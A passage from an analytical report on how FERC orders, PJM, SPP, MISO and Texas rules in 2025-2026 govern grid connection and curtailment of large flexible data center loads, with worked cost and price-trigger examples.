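PJM would need FERC's approval to hold a separate auction for data centers, as it does for any change to its tariff. In 2026, FERC pressed grid operators to write rules for large loads, including flexible ones. So far it has ordered only PJM to offer flexible service, and only to campuses that share a grid connection with a power plant. For other campuses, grid operators must propose rules or explain why they don't need them.

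### The Energy Department's proposal

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for connecting large loads to the interstate transmission system and directed it to consider new rules. The law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* outlines the proposal, which covered loads of 20 MW or more. The department wanted standard study deposits, joint studies of new loads and new power plants, and a rule that each large load pay 100% of the cost of its network upgrades. The department also suggested the expedited studies for curtailable loads described earlier, which would have directly rewarded a company like OpenAI.

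The most disputed part was the department's claim that FERC has authority over large loads that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. FERC had historically avoided regulating how customers connect to the grid. State regulators objected to the claim, even though the department said states would keep control of retail sales and the siting of power plants. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties, including four pages from OpenAI.

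### Three services for co-located campuses

FERC was already working on a narrower problem in PJM involving co-location, which means placing a large load behind the same grid connection as a power plant. A co-located campus may get most of its power from the plant, but PJM's tariff didn't make clear what grid service the campus needed. On 18 December 2025, FERC found the tariff "unjust and unreasonable," the legal standard for ordering a change, and told PJM to add three services.

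PJM's standard network service covers a campus's whole demand, including the part that the neighboring plant supplies. FERC concluded that requiring this service for a campus that can limit its draw could lead to "costly and inefficient" construction. A 1,000 MW campus beside a 600 MW plant could instead use one of the new services:

| Service | What the campus gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
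| Interim non-firm | Grid power before the upgrades for full service are complete | PJM can curtail it until then |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed reservation, such as 400 MW | It can't draw more than 400 MW, even if the plant fails |
| Non-firm contract demand | Grid power up to an agreed limit when the lines have room | It has no assured supply when lines are full or in an emergency |

With firm contract demand, PJM plans for and buys capacity only for the amount reserved, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Non-firm contract demand carries no capacity charge because PJM doesn't have to include that load in its resource adequacy planning, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Using non-firm contract demand for 400 MW would save the $47 million a year calculated earlier.

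In exchange, the customer needs controls that keep its power draw within the approved limit. These may include a special protection scheme, which acts automatically when something on the grid fails. If the 600 MW plant broke down, a campus with 400 MW of firm contract demand would have to cut its consumption by 600 MW almost immediately.

Foley & Lardner expected the interim service to bring power sooner because a campus could start up before its upgrades were complete. In June 2026, FERC set some of the rates and terms for the three services and required PJM to revise other parts of its proposal, including the study procedures, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

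### The six orders of June 2026

On 16 April 2026, FERC said it intended to act on the Energy Department's proposal. It agreed that there was an "urgent need for thoughtful reforms" but didn't order any yet. On 18 June, it issued separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates: PJM, MISO, SPP, and the operators for California, New York and New England.

These are show cause orders. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appears to be unjust and unreasonable because it lacks rules for large loads. PJM and the companies that own its transmission lines had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how to fix it. They could also file their own changes, which FERC strongly encouraged. PJM therefore gets the first chance to design a service for flexible campuses, and FERC then decides whether to accept it.

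FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argued that this would be faster than writing a national rule. She cited as one example Order 2222, the earlier order on small devices, which FERC proposed in November 2016. Grid operators were still completing the paperwork for it in 2026. White & Case sees legal risks in her approach. FERC relied mainly on comments about a national rule, which may not be enough evidence against an individual operator's tariff. Running six cases at once may also make it harder for interested parties to take part.

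In August, FERC paused the PJM case for 90 days so that PJM and the transmission owners could develop proposals with their members (FERC, 2026). This moved the deadline for responses from 17 August to 16 November, and the pause continues for any party that filed its own changes by the new deadline. The operators filed their proposals with FERC in November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

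In June, Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators failed to address its concerns. He called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

### What FERC wants in PJM's tariff

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connects at more than 69 kV, and is not co-located with a power plant. PJM may propose a different definition.

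FERC defines a flexible large load as one that is "willing and able" to limit its withdrawals from the transmission system "under certain conditions," but it doesn't specify the conditions or a minimum reduction. A 1,000 MW campus that could shed only 20 MW would count as flexible, so PJM still has to write the terms that a planner would need.

The order first addresses how customers apply for service, how engineers study the requests, and how large loads operate afterward. FERC suggested that PJM accept applications at any time, charge a non-refundable fee, and ask for stronger evidence of readiness as a study progresses. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests for the same customer. Within 60 to 90 days, they would receive a list of necessary upgrades, with non-binding estimates of cost and construction time. Engineers would also have to consider quicker alternatives to new lines,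 such as dynamic line rating, and explain any decision not to use them.

Once a campus was running, PJM would receive hourly forecasts and live meter data. The transmission customer would pay for equipment that lets PJM disconnect the campus remotely when reliability requires it. FERC also suggested limiting how fast a campus's demand can change and requiring campuses to stay connected through brief disturbances. These rules would apply to both firm and flexible campuses, and would give planners some of the control they need before they can rely on a promised reduction in demand.

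The order's cost provisions deal with campuses that use less power than planned or never open. FERC suggested a cost recovery agreement in which the transmission customer would pay a minimum amount toward the cost of the grid and post financial security. The minimum would depend on the megawatts of service requested, so a campus that reserved less might owe less. PJM would publish a searchable list of the local upgrades needed for large loads, with their estimated costs. State regulators could use the list when setting retail rates.

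Buckeye Power, an electric cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's part of PJM, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. FERC wrote that it did not intend to change how PJM divides regional costs. This helps explain why consumer advocates from five states complained that the order failed to settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

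FERC also wants PJM to make it easier to connect a power plant that serves a large load nearby, such as one within two substations. If the plant's owner agrees to match its output to the load's hourly forecast, the pair may have little effect on the wider grid, so engineers can study mainly the local equipment. The developer Eolian told FERC that PJM had studied one of its projects without considering the demand expected nearby. Eolian says the project was canceled because of the costly upgrades required by the study. A rule like this could help OpenAI where it brings new generation, but not where it only offers to use less power.

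### Whether flexibility must earn faster service

Paragraphs 85 to 87 of the PJM order, on services for flexible loads, come closest to OpenAI's request. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff is deficient because it lacks services that reflect a flexible load's ability to limit its use of the grid. PJM must either propose changes or explain why it shouldn't extend the three co-location services to flexible campuses with no power plant beside them.

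Those paragraphs don't require PJM to connect a flexible campus sooner. FERC wrote that the new services "could help timely interconnect flexible large loads," and it cited comments that flexibility may defer or reduce upgrades. But it set no connection date for flexible customers and gave them no priority. The 60-to-90-day study limit would apply to every large load, so the PJM order doesn't include the special fast study the Energy Department suggested for curtailable loads.

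A flexible campus waiting for an upgrade could still get power sooner, because interim service would act as the kind of "bridge" described earlier.

An earlier passage on connection studies may matter just as much. FERC is concerned that PJM has no rules for taking a flexible load's limits into account. Doing so could "lessen or potentially avoid the need for certain Network Upgrades." Farmer and colleagues wanted a similar change, in which engineers study the campus at its reduced demand.

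FERC asked but did not resolve how regional and local planners would account for flexible loads when they don't know how many there will be, where they will be, or which service they will choose.

A data center company may also be unable to choose flexible service on its own. FERC's rules apply to the "eligible customer," which is usually the utility or supplier that arranges transmission for the campus. A campus qualifies only where state law or a utility's voluntary offer lets it buy transmission separately. Elsewhere, OpenAI would need its supplier to request flexible service, and the state would still regulate the retail terms.

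PJM may still argue that its current tariff is adequate, so White & Case overstates PJM's obligation when it writes that FERC "directed the RTOs to implement" new services for flexible loads. But FERC's preliminary finding makes PJM's argument hard to win, and PJM will probably have to offer some form of flexible service.

### The rejection of PJM's curtailment plan

Meanwhile, PJM had been developing a tougher policy for generation shortages. In January 2026, its board chose a plan that would require large loads to bring their own capacity or accept curtailment at PJM's request. The region's market monitor wanted to go further and keep large loads from starting up until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the monitor's complaint.

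PJM's plan would have let new data centers connect without new supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid was short, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, including a proposed interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity, but kept two small pieces. FERC said that curtailing large loads without matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).

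FERC's June order suggests why it saw a conflict with the states. In the order, FERC recognized that states regulate retail sales to large loads and choose their own mix of power plants. A rule that makes a retail customer's supply less secure because the customer didn't bring a new power plant affects both.

Cutting power only to data centers without matching new generation could also be discriminatory. Suppose two 500 MW data centers draw the same power during a heat wave, but only one has matching new generation. Cutting off the other may seem unfair, since both add equally to demand at that moment. PJM could reply that the region would have no shortage if every new campus brought its own supply. That is a reasonable argument for charging the campus without new generation more, but it doesn't establish that PJM, rather than the state, should decide whose power to cut.

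FERC still allows data centers to be curtailed in some cases. Operators can cut off customers in an emergency, and in June FERC approved a temporary non-firm service for large loads in SPP. Under the services FERC has proposed for PJM, a customer could still request ordinary firm service, or could accept curtailment if the lower cost or earlier start was worth it. PJM's plan apparently did not offer that choice to a new campus without matching generation.

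The line between voluntary and compulsory curtailment is not entirely clear. A developer could have accepted PJM's terms or built elsewhere, so in a sense its agreement to be curtailed was voluntary too, though consent is more convincing when the customer has a real alternative. FERC's legal position is probably also stronger when it approves cuts to relieve a full transmission line, which it plainly regulates, than when a grid operator uses cuts to make up for a shortage of power plants.

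The decision preserves some of OpenAI's bargaining power, but PJM's plan would also have let campuses connect before anyone built generation for them. OpenAI now has to seek that option from individual utilities and states, or wait for FERC to approve a different service.

### What states can require

The October decision left the issue "largely in the hands of states," according to a news report quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state commission could presumably make curtailment a condition of retail service for new data centers. The permitting bill in the Senate would explicitly allow states to do this, but it had not become law when Geman reported on it in early November 2026.

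The bill would allow but not require states to set such conditions. This could be a problem in PJM, where the states share a power supply. If Virginia required its data centers to cut demand in a shortage and Ohio didn't, Ohio's customers would benefit from Virginia's cuts. Developers might also move their projects to Ohio. Either result would make a state reluctant to act first.

In June, FERC tried to avoid a larger dispute with the states. It claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads. It reasoned that these studies determine which upgrades get built, and that the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. It left the states to decide retail terms, who may sell power, and where data centers are built. The Energy Department had argued that federal authority extends to other parts of the connection process,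 but FERC didn't decide that question.

Commissioner Judy Chang hoped this restraint would "assuage concerns" among state regulators and invited them to say if they still saw a jurisdictional problem. But LaCerte urged states to act quickly on their own rules for large loads, and said FERC "will not hesitate" to use more of its authority over transmission "if our hand is forced." White & Case expects the argument over jurisdiction to continue.

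### Why the orders don't bind Georgia Power

The six grid operators cover nearly two-thirds of the load subject to federally regulated rates, according to Swett. The rest includes Georgia Power, whose parent, Southern Company, doesn't belong to a grid operator. FERC kept its national proceeding open, and Swett encouraged utilities outside the six regions to file their own reforms but set no deadline.

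OpenAI's model agreement therefore comes from a place where the June orders don't apply and one utility could agree to a reduction in demand without waiting for a new federal service.

To get a similar agreement in Pennsylvania, OpenAI would have to persuade both the local transmission owner and PJM. FERC's orders may eventually make that easier by giving PJM standard services and study rules. They would also give Pennsylvania's customers a public list of the grid upgrades needed for large loads and the expected cost of each, which Georgia's customers don't have.

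## What grid operators have proposed and adopted

Before it issued the June orders, FERC had already approved a non-firm service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains. Texas had passed its own curtailment law a year before the orders. All six grid operators that received the orders filed proposals in November 2026, and FERC has not yet ruled on them.

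### SPP's conditional service

SPP designed its Conditional High Impact Large Load Service to get data centers and other large loads online quickly, as Howland reports in *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (2026). In return, SPP can cut their power when the grid is under strain. The service took effect on 1 July.

SPP's rules cover new loads of at least 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less, and at least 50 MW on higher-voltage lines. SPP aims to study each large load within 90 days. A customer on conditional service can draw power before the upgrades for firm service are complete. It moves to firm service once SPP can supply its full demand under the usual reliability rules. That may require a new line, a new power plant or both.

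SPP is in a better position than PJM to offer this. According to the law blog Climate Solutions Law (2026), all 65 utilities and suppliers that must secure capacity in SPP met their requirements for summer 2026. SPP's eastern area had about 5,750 MW more than it needed. The first conditional customers may therefore lose power more often because transmission lines are full than because there are too few power plants. But a single 3,000 MW campus on firm service would use more than half of the surplus. SPP also has a fast-track process for new power plants, with 36 active requests totaling about 13.3 GW. Those plants could help conditional customers move to firm service later.

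SPP was already revising the service in its first month. Climate Solutions Law reports that SPP wants to set a minimum speed at which customers must reduce their demand, and to clarify "resource commitment sequencing." That presumably means deciding which power plants SPP has to start before it cuts a conditional customer's power. Customers would want to know this before signing, because it could determine whether they face 20 hours of cuts a year or 200.

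SPP has been developing a separate service for large loads that adjust their demand to the market price. It planned to file the proposal with FERC by mid-November.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

FERC's orders don't apply to ERCOT, so Texas wrote its own rules. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers with a demand of 75 MW or more at one site, and state regulators can lower that threshold.

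The best-known provision of Senate Bill 6 requires large customers that connect after 31 December 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand during rotating outages, with exceptions for some critical facilities. ERCOT orders these outages when it has run out of other ways to balance the grid. Utilities usually carry them out by switching off neighborhood circuits, which don't serve a data center campus connected directly to the transmission system.

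In an emergency, ERCOT can also act before an outage by ordering a campus to run its backup generators or use less power, if those generators can carry at least half of the campus's demand. ERCOT first has to use most of the reserves and other services it buys in the market.

The law also requires regulators to create a paid service in which large customers compete to offer reductions in demand. ERCOT must give them at least 24 hours' notice, and they must stay off until the emergency ends or ERCOT recalls them. Customers that already cut their demand when wholesale prices rise can't take part. This keeps Texas from paying for reductions that would happen anyway, but it also seems to exclude Bitcoin miners, who have the best record of reducing demand.

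These provisions make new campuses share the burden of a grid emergency, whether or not their owners have offered to be flexible, but none of them gives a flexible campus an earlier connection. Because the state wrote the rule, Texas avoids the conflict with state authority that helped lead FERC to reject PJM's curtailment plan.

Developers also have to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. A developer could still make duplicate requests in Oklahoma or Georgia without telling ERCOT.

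### The November filings

Howland reports that PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together, while other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investor newsletter, compares specific terms from the six filings and cites an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

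PJM's announcement confirms the one-year study and the new services for flexible loads, but it doesn't mention a five-minute response rule or suspensions. Those two terms, the price triggers, and the November fees and funding limits in the table come only from Gayed, so they are less certain. He also uses the filings to promote shares in GE Vernova, a maker of gas turbines and grid equipment, which is more of a reason to doubt his conclusions than his figures.

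| Grid operator | Study time | Services for flexible loads | Curtailment trigger and notice | Penalty for not responding | Fees and upgrade costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 12 months, together with power plants | Interim non-firm, firm contract demand, non-firm contract demand | PJM's instruction, with 5 minutes to respond | 120-day suspension, then termination | – |
| MISO | 120 days for loads over 200 MW with new generation (October proposal) | Non-firm | $100 per MWh | – | $250,000 application fee; customer pays for upgrades even if it never builds |
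| SPP | 90 days (existing process) | Conditional service, already in effect | $25 per MWh | – | Region funds up to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less |
| NYISO (New York) | – | Non-firm | $200 per MWh | – | – |
| ISO New England | – | Non-firm | $250 per MWh | – | – |
| CAISO (California) | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that neither Gayed nor the operator's announcement gives the term. The operator may still have proposed one.

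MISO's $250,000 application fee probably won't keep speculative projects out of the queue by itself, though Gayed thinks the fees will. For a 1,000 MW campus, the fee is $250 per megawatt, while the Georgia campus will cost at least $6 million per megawatt to build. A developer could apply for twenty sites for $5 million. Having to pay for upgrades at a site that never opens is a much better deterrent, because a single substation or line can cost far more than the fee.

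SPP's funding limit is $500,000 per megawatt up to a maximum of $25 million, which applies to any load of 50 MW or more. If the customer has to pay the rest, a gigawatt campus that needs a $400 million line would owe $375 million, giving it a strong reason to offer enough flexibility to avoid the line.

### How a price trigger works

In these markets, the price of power varies by location. When a line into a district is full, the operator has to run a more expensive plant inside the district, and the local price rises. A price trigger is the price at which the operator's software cuts a non-firm customer's supply instead of using more expensive power.

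Suppose a line can bring 1,000 MW into a district at $30 per MWh. The neighbors use 600 MW, the campus wants 1,000 MW, and the district has a 600 MW gas plant that costs $180 per MWh to run. With a trigger of $100, the software cuts the campus to 400 MW and leaves the plant off. With a trigger of $200, the plant runs and the campus keeps all 1,000 MW. The operator would cut the campus only if the plant broke down or the price rose further.

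A campus in this district would lose 600 MW under MISO's or SPP's reported trigger but nothing under New York's or New England's.

It is unclear what SPP's $25 trigger measures, but it more likely applies to the extra cost of getting around a full line than to the price of power itself. Wholesale power in SPP has averaged roughly $25 to $30 per MWh in recent years, so a trigger based on that price would cut the campus's power during a large part of the year, which few data centers could accept. In the example, the extra cost is $150 per MWh, the difference between the gas plant and the cheaper power outside.

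A low trigger wastes valuable computing. Running the gas plant for an hour costs $90,000 more than importing the same power would if the line had room. Cutting 600 MW of computing for that hour loses about $1.8 million of work, at the earlier estimate of $3,000 per MWh, so the campus would be much better off paying the $90,000.

The neighbors might still prefer the low trigger. When the gas plant sets the price, their suppliers may also have to pay $180 per MWh for the neighbors' 600 MW, so the campus's demand could cost those suppliers another $90,000 an hour. An operator could instead let the campus keep its power and charge it for both effects, but a fixed trigger is easier to put in a tariff.

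A campus that responds to a local price trigger would still need a separate commitment before planners could count on it in a regional shortage.

### PJM's one-year study

PJM's Fast Energization proposal would study power plants and the transmission service for large loads in a single process and cut the projected time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

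Studying a new power plant and a new data center together can avoid unnecessary upgrades. Suppose a 600 MW plant and a 600 MW data center are planned near each other, where the lines have room for only 300 MW more in either direction. Separate studies would find that the lines can't carry away all the plant's power or bring in all the power the data center needs. If both open, little power has to travel over those lines, although engineers still have to check what happens when either one suddenly stops.

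The disadvantage is that each project now depends on the other. If the plant's developer drops out, the campus needs another 300 MW of line capacity after all, and the engineers have to repeat part of the study. With dozens of projects in a group, one withdrawal can change the results for many of them.

PJM proposes to remove weak projects early. Developers would get quick initial results, then decide whether to meet readiness and financial requirements stricter than PJM's current ones. PJM would still serve projects in the order they become ready. The quick initial results may also be a response to FERC's suggested 60-to-90-day deadline.

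PJM Inside Lines gives several reasons for the change. Large loads are the only major source of growth in the region's demand, and power plants and transmission lines aren't opening fast enough to keep up. PJM can speed up its studies, though not construction. It also handles transmission service for large loads through separate processes, so states have trouble seeing the total cost. Under the proposal, states would see how much each improvement for data centers costs and could charge the data centers for it.

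The last of these could protect other customers even if the study is slow. The time saving is less certain, because a faster study doesn't always lead to a faster connection.

### What PJM would ask of flexible loads

Gayed reports that PJM now proposes to offer its three co-location services to any qualifying large load. In PJM's territory, this change would help OpenAI the most, because a data center campus could use interim service without having a power plant next door.

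Interim service might also change where developers build. FERC believed that delays in ordinary connections were a key reason for co-locating with power plants, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. If a campus can get interim service anywhere, developers have less reason to co-locate.

Gayed reports that customers on these services would have to cut their electricity use within five minutes of PJM's instruction. PJM would suspend a customer's service for 120 days after one failure to do so and end it after another.

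In an April filing, PJM (2026) had already defended this approach for co-located campuses, arguing that the size and speed of large-load growth made the grid less reliable, which justified non-monetary penalties on top of fines. Adding such penalties seems right for companies whose computing is worth thousands of dollars per MWh. At the $70 million a day assumed earlier for 1,000 MW of chips, a 120-day suspension would cost about $8.4 billion in computing, before subtracting the cost of the chips. No sensible operator would risk that to avoid losing about $12 million by obeying a four-hour instruction.

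The larger danger is that a campus could lose four months of service by accident, because of a software fault or a battery that doesn't start. Lenders would presumably worry about this, and the campus might keep extra batteries or reduce its demand by more than PJM asked. A tariff could allow for accidents, for example by excusing a campus that delivered 95% of the cut, while keeping a strong penalty for ignoring PJM.

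Power Magazine describes the emergency sequence in the curtailment plan that PJM proposed earlier. PJM would first draw on its available power plants and on customers who reduce demand in response to prices. It would then cut certain non-firm exchanges with other regions and, where available, some non-firm transmission service. Next, it would curtail large loads without their own capacity, a step that PJM's Christopher Pilong said would come "prior to impacting existing customers." It would then turn to its older demand response programs.

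FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. If PJM keeps the rest of the sequence anyway, a data center campus on non-firm service would lose power before a factory in an ordinary demand response program. The factory is paid for being available to cut its power use, while the campus gets lower charges or an earlier start.

### Staying connected during a fault

A separate PJM filing deals with data centers that leave the grid without being asked. On 22 July 2026, a routine transmission disturbance caused nearly 3.9 GW of data centers to switch to their own generators. It was the largest such event in PJM's history and affected voltage and frequency across the eastern US grid, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

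The drop equaled almost 40% of the large computing loads PJM serves, which total about 10 GW, and was almost four times the reduction OpenAI has promised in Georgia. It is accidental evidence that data centers can take gigawatts of demand off the grid almost at once and keep running. But operators had no warning and no control over how fast the demand disappeared, so the drop endangered the grid.

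The proposed rule would require computing loads of 50 MW or more to stay connected through specified dips in voltage and frequency. New sites would have to show compliance before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to do so. PJM also plans to develop limits on how quickly large loads can change their demand.

A flexible campus would have to satisfy both this rule and the five-minute rule. Its controls would need to ignore a brief voltage dip but respond to a PJM instruction, even if the two came within seconds of each other. A campus that reduces its grid demand by switching to backup generators would probably have to change the settings that now trigger the switch automatically.

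### A campus that can cut 1,000 MW for four hours

Suppose a 3,000 MW campus can drop to 2,000 MW with an hour's notice and stay there for four hours.

A 3,000 MW campus that promises to cut its demand by 1,000 MW when needed is most likely to open early where existing lines can carry 2,000 MW under the worst conditions but not 3,000 MW. SPP's conditional service is already available for such a campus. In PJM, the campus could use interim service for the last 1,000 MW while the utility built the upgrades. If the lines could carry only 1,500 MW, the same promise would support a 2,500 MW campus, so the developer could open part of the site early and wait for the rest.

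But a data center that needs an hour's notice would not meet PJM's reported five-minute rule. Batteries could supply the 1,000 MW for the remaining 55 minutes. This would take about 920 MWh of storage, which would cost roughly $180 million at the earlier price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. Opening the 1,000 MW of computing three days sooner would be worth more than the batteries would cost.

Price triggers could cause the same problem. Grid operators typically set real-time prices every five minutes, so a spike might be over before the campus had reduced its demand. If the operator relied on prices set the day before, an hour would be plenty of time. SPP's planned minimum speed for reducing demand will also matter. Cutting 1,000 MW at a steady rate takes about 17 MW a minute over an hour, or 200 MW a minute over five minutes.

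The four-hour limit is harder to fix. If a line stays full for seven hours on a hot day, the campus would return to 3,000 MW after four hours, while the line was still overloaded. If the limit comes from battery capacity, batteries holding 4,000 MWh could supply about 570 MW for all seven hours, but not 1,000 MW. If it comes from customers' deadlines, OpenAI could pay those customers to wait longer, or pause more of its own research.

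Under Texas's paid service, the campus would get much more notice than it needs but might have to stay off for the whole emergency. During the winter storm of February 2021, the outages ERCOT ordered lasted about three days. With its four-hour limit, the campus could help for only a small part of an emergency that long. Under the shutoff rule, the limit would make no difference, because the utility could cut the campus's power anyway.

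Flexibility would also make no difference to whether a campus qualifies for MISO's 120-day study. According to Howland (2026), in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*, the study is for loads over 200 MW that have new generation in the same local zone, which usually means the same state. SPP's and PJM's services would do little for a site where the lines can already carry 3,000 MW, or where the campus's own transformers will arrive after the line is built.

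OpenAI's general offer to agree on "how much, how quickly and for how long" therefore doesn't show whether a campus could use these services. A campus that can cut its power use within five minutes, with no fixed time limit, could use most of them, but one that needs an hour's notice to cut a gigawatt for up to four hours could use few without added equipment or a special contract.

### The case against PJM's combined queue

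Large electricity buyers have criticized PJM's plan. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026), who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that the plan will slow both new power plants and customer connections. He calls the combined process a "mega queue," and the association's members would have to use it.

Large loads don't have to wait in a PJM queue now. A campus with a simple request to its local transmission owner may get an answer sooner than the slowest power plant in the region does. Under the new process, that campus could have to wait for results that also depend on dozens of plants.

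PJM's record with generators weakens its case. In 2022, it stopped reviewing new generator applications while it worked through a backlog, and developers waited years for it to resume. Adding the region's expected 30 GW of new data centers to the generator studies would make a one-year deadline much harder to meet.

But projects still affect each other when they are studied separately. If PJM approves a campus assuming that a nearby plant will open, and the plant's study then takes two more years, the campus may have a connection but no power. PJM's plan should work better than separate studies if its financial requirements remove most of the doubtful projects before the detailed work begins. If developers keep dropping out after that, Miller is probably right that everyone will wait longer.

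PJM could reduce this risk by letting flexible campuses leave the group. A campus that can stay within the capacity of existing lines changes its neighbors' results much less than a firm one, so engineers could approve it for interim service after the initial screening. PJM did not promise this in its announcement, which describes a one-year process for firm and flexible loads alike.

### When FERC will decide

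According to Gayed, ISO New England filed on 13 November; PJM, MISO and the New York and California grid operators filed on 16 November; and SPP filed on 18 and 19 November. All the proposals were still pending in early December. MISO's existing 120-day proposal is separate from its November filing.

Interested parties usually have about 30 days to respond, which would give them until mid-December, according to RMI. PJM asked for a 60-day response period, ending in mid-January, and wants a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. It wants the ride-through rules to take effect earlier, on 16 January.

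The operators filed under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, so PJM has to show that its plan is reasonable, not that it is better than the alternatives. FERC can reject the plan or ask for changes, but it generally can't replace it with a substantially different one unless PJM agrees. Miller's association therefore has to do more than show that separate queues would work better.

FERC has more freedom in the show cause cases it opened in June, because it can set new rules itself if it finds an operator's current ones unreasonable. This gives PJM a reason to accept changes to its plan, especially after the October rejection.

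Even if FERC approves PJM's proposal in March, a campus entering a one-year study that spring would get its final results in spring 2028. Georgia Power expects to start supplying OpenAI's Effingham County campus in 2028.
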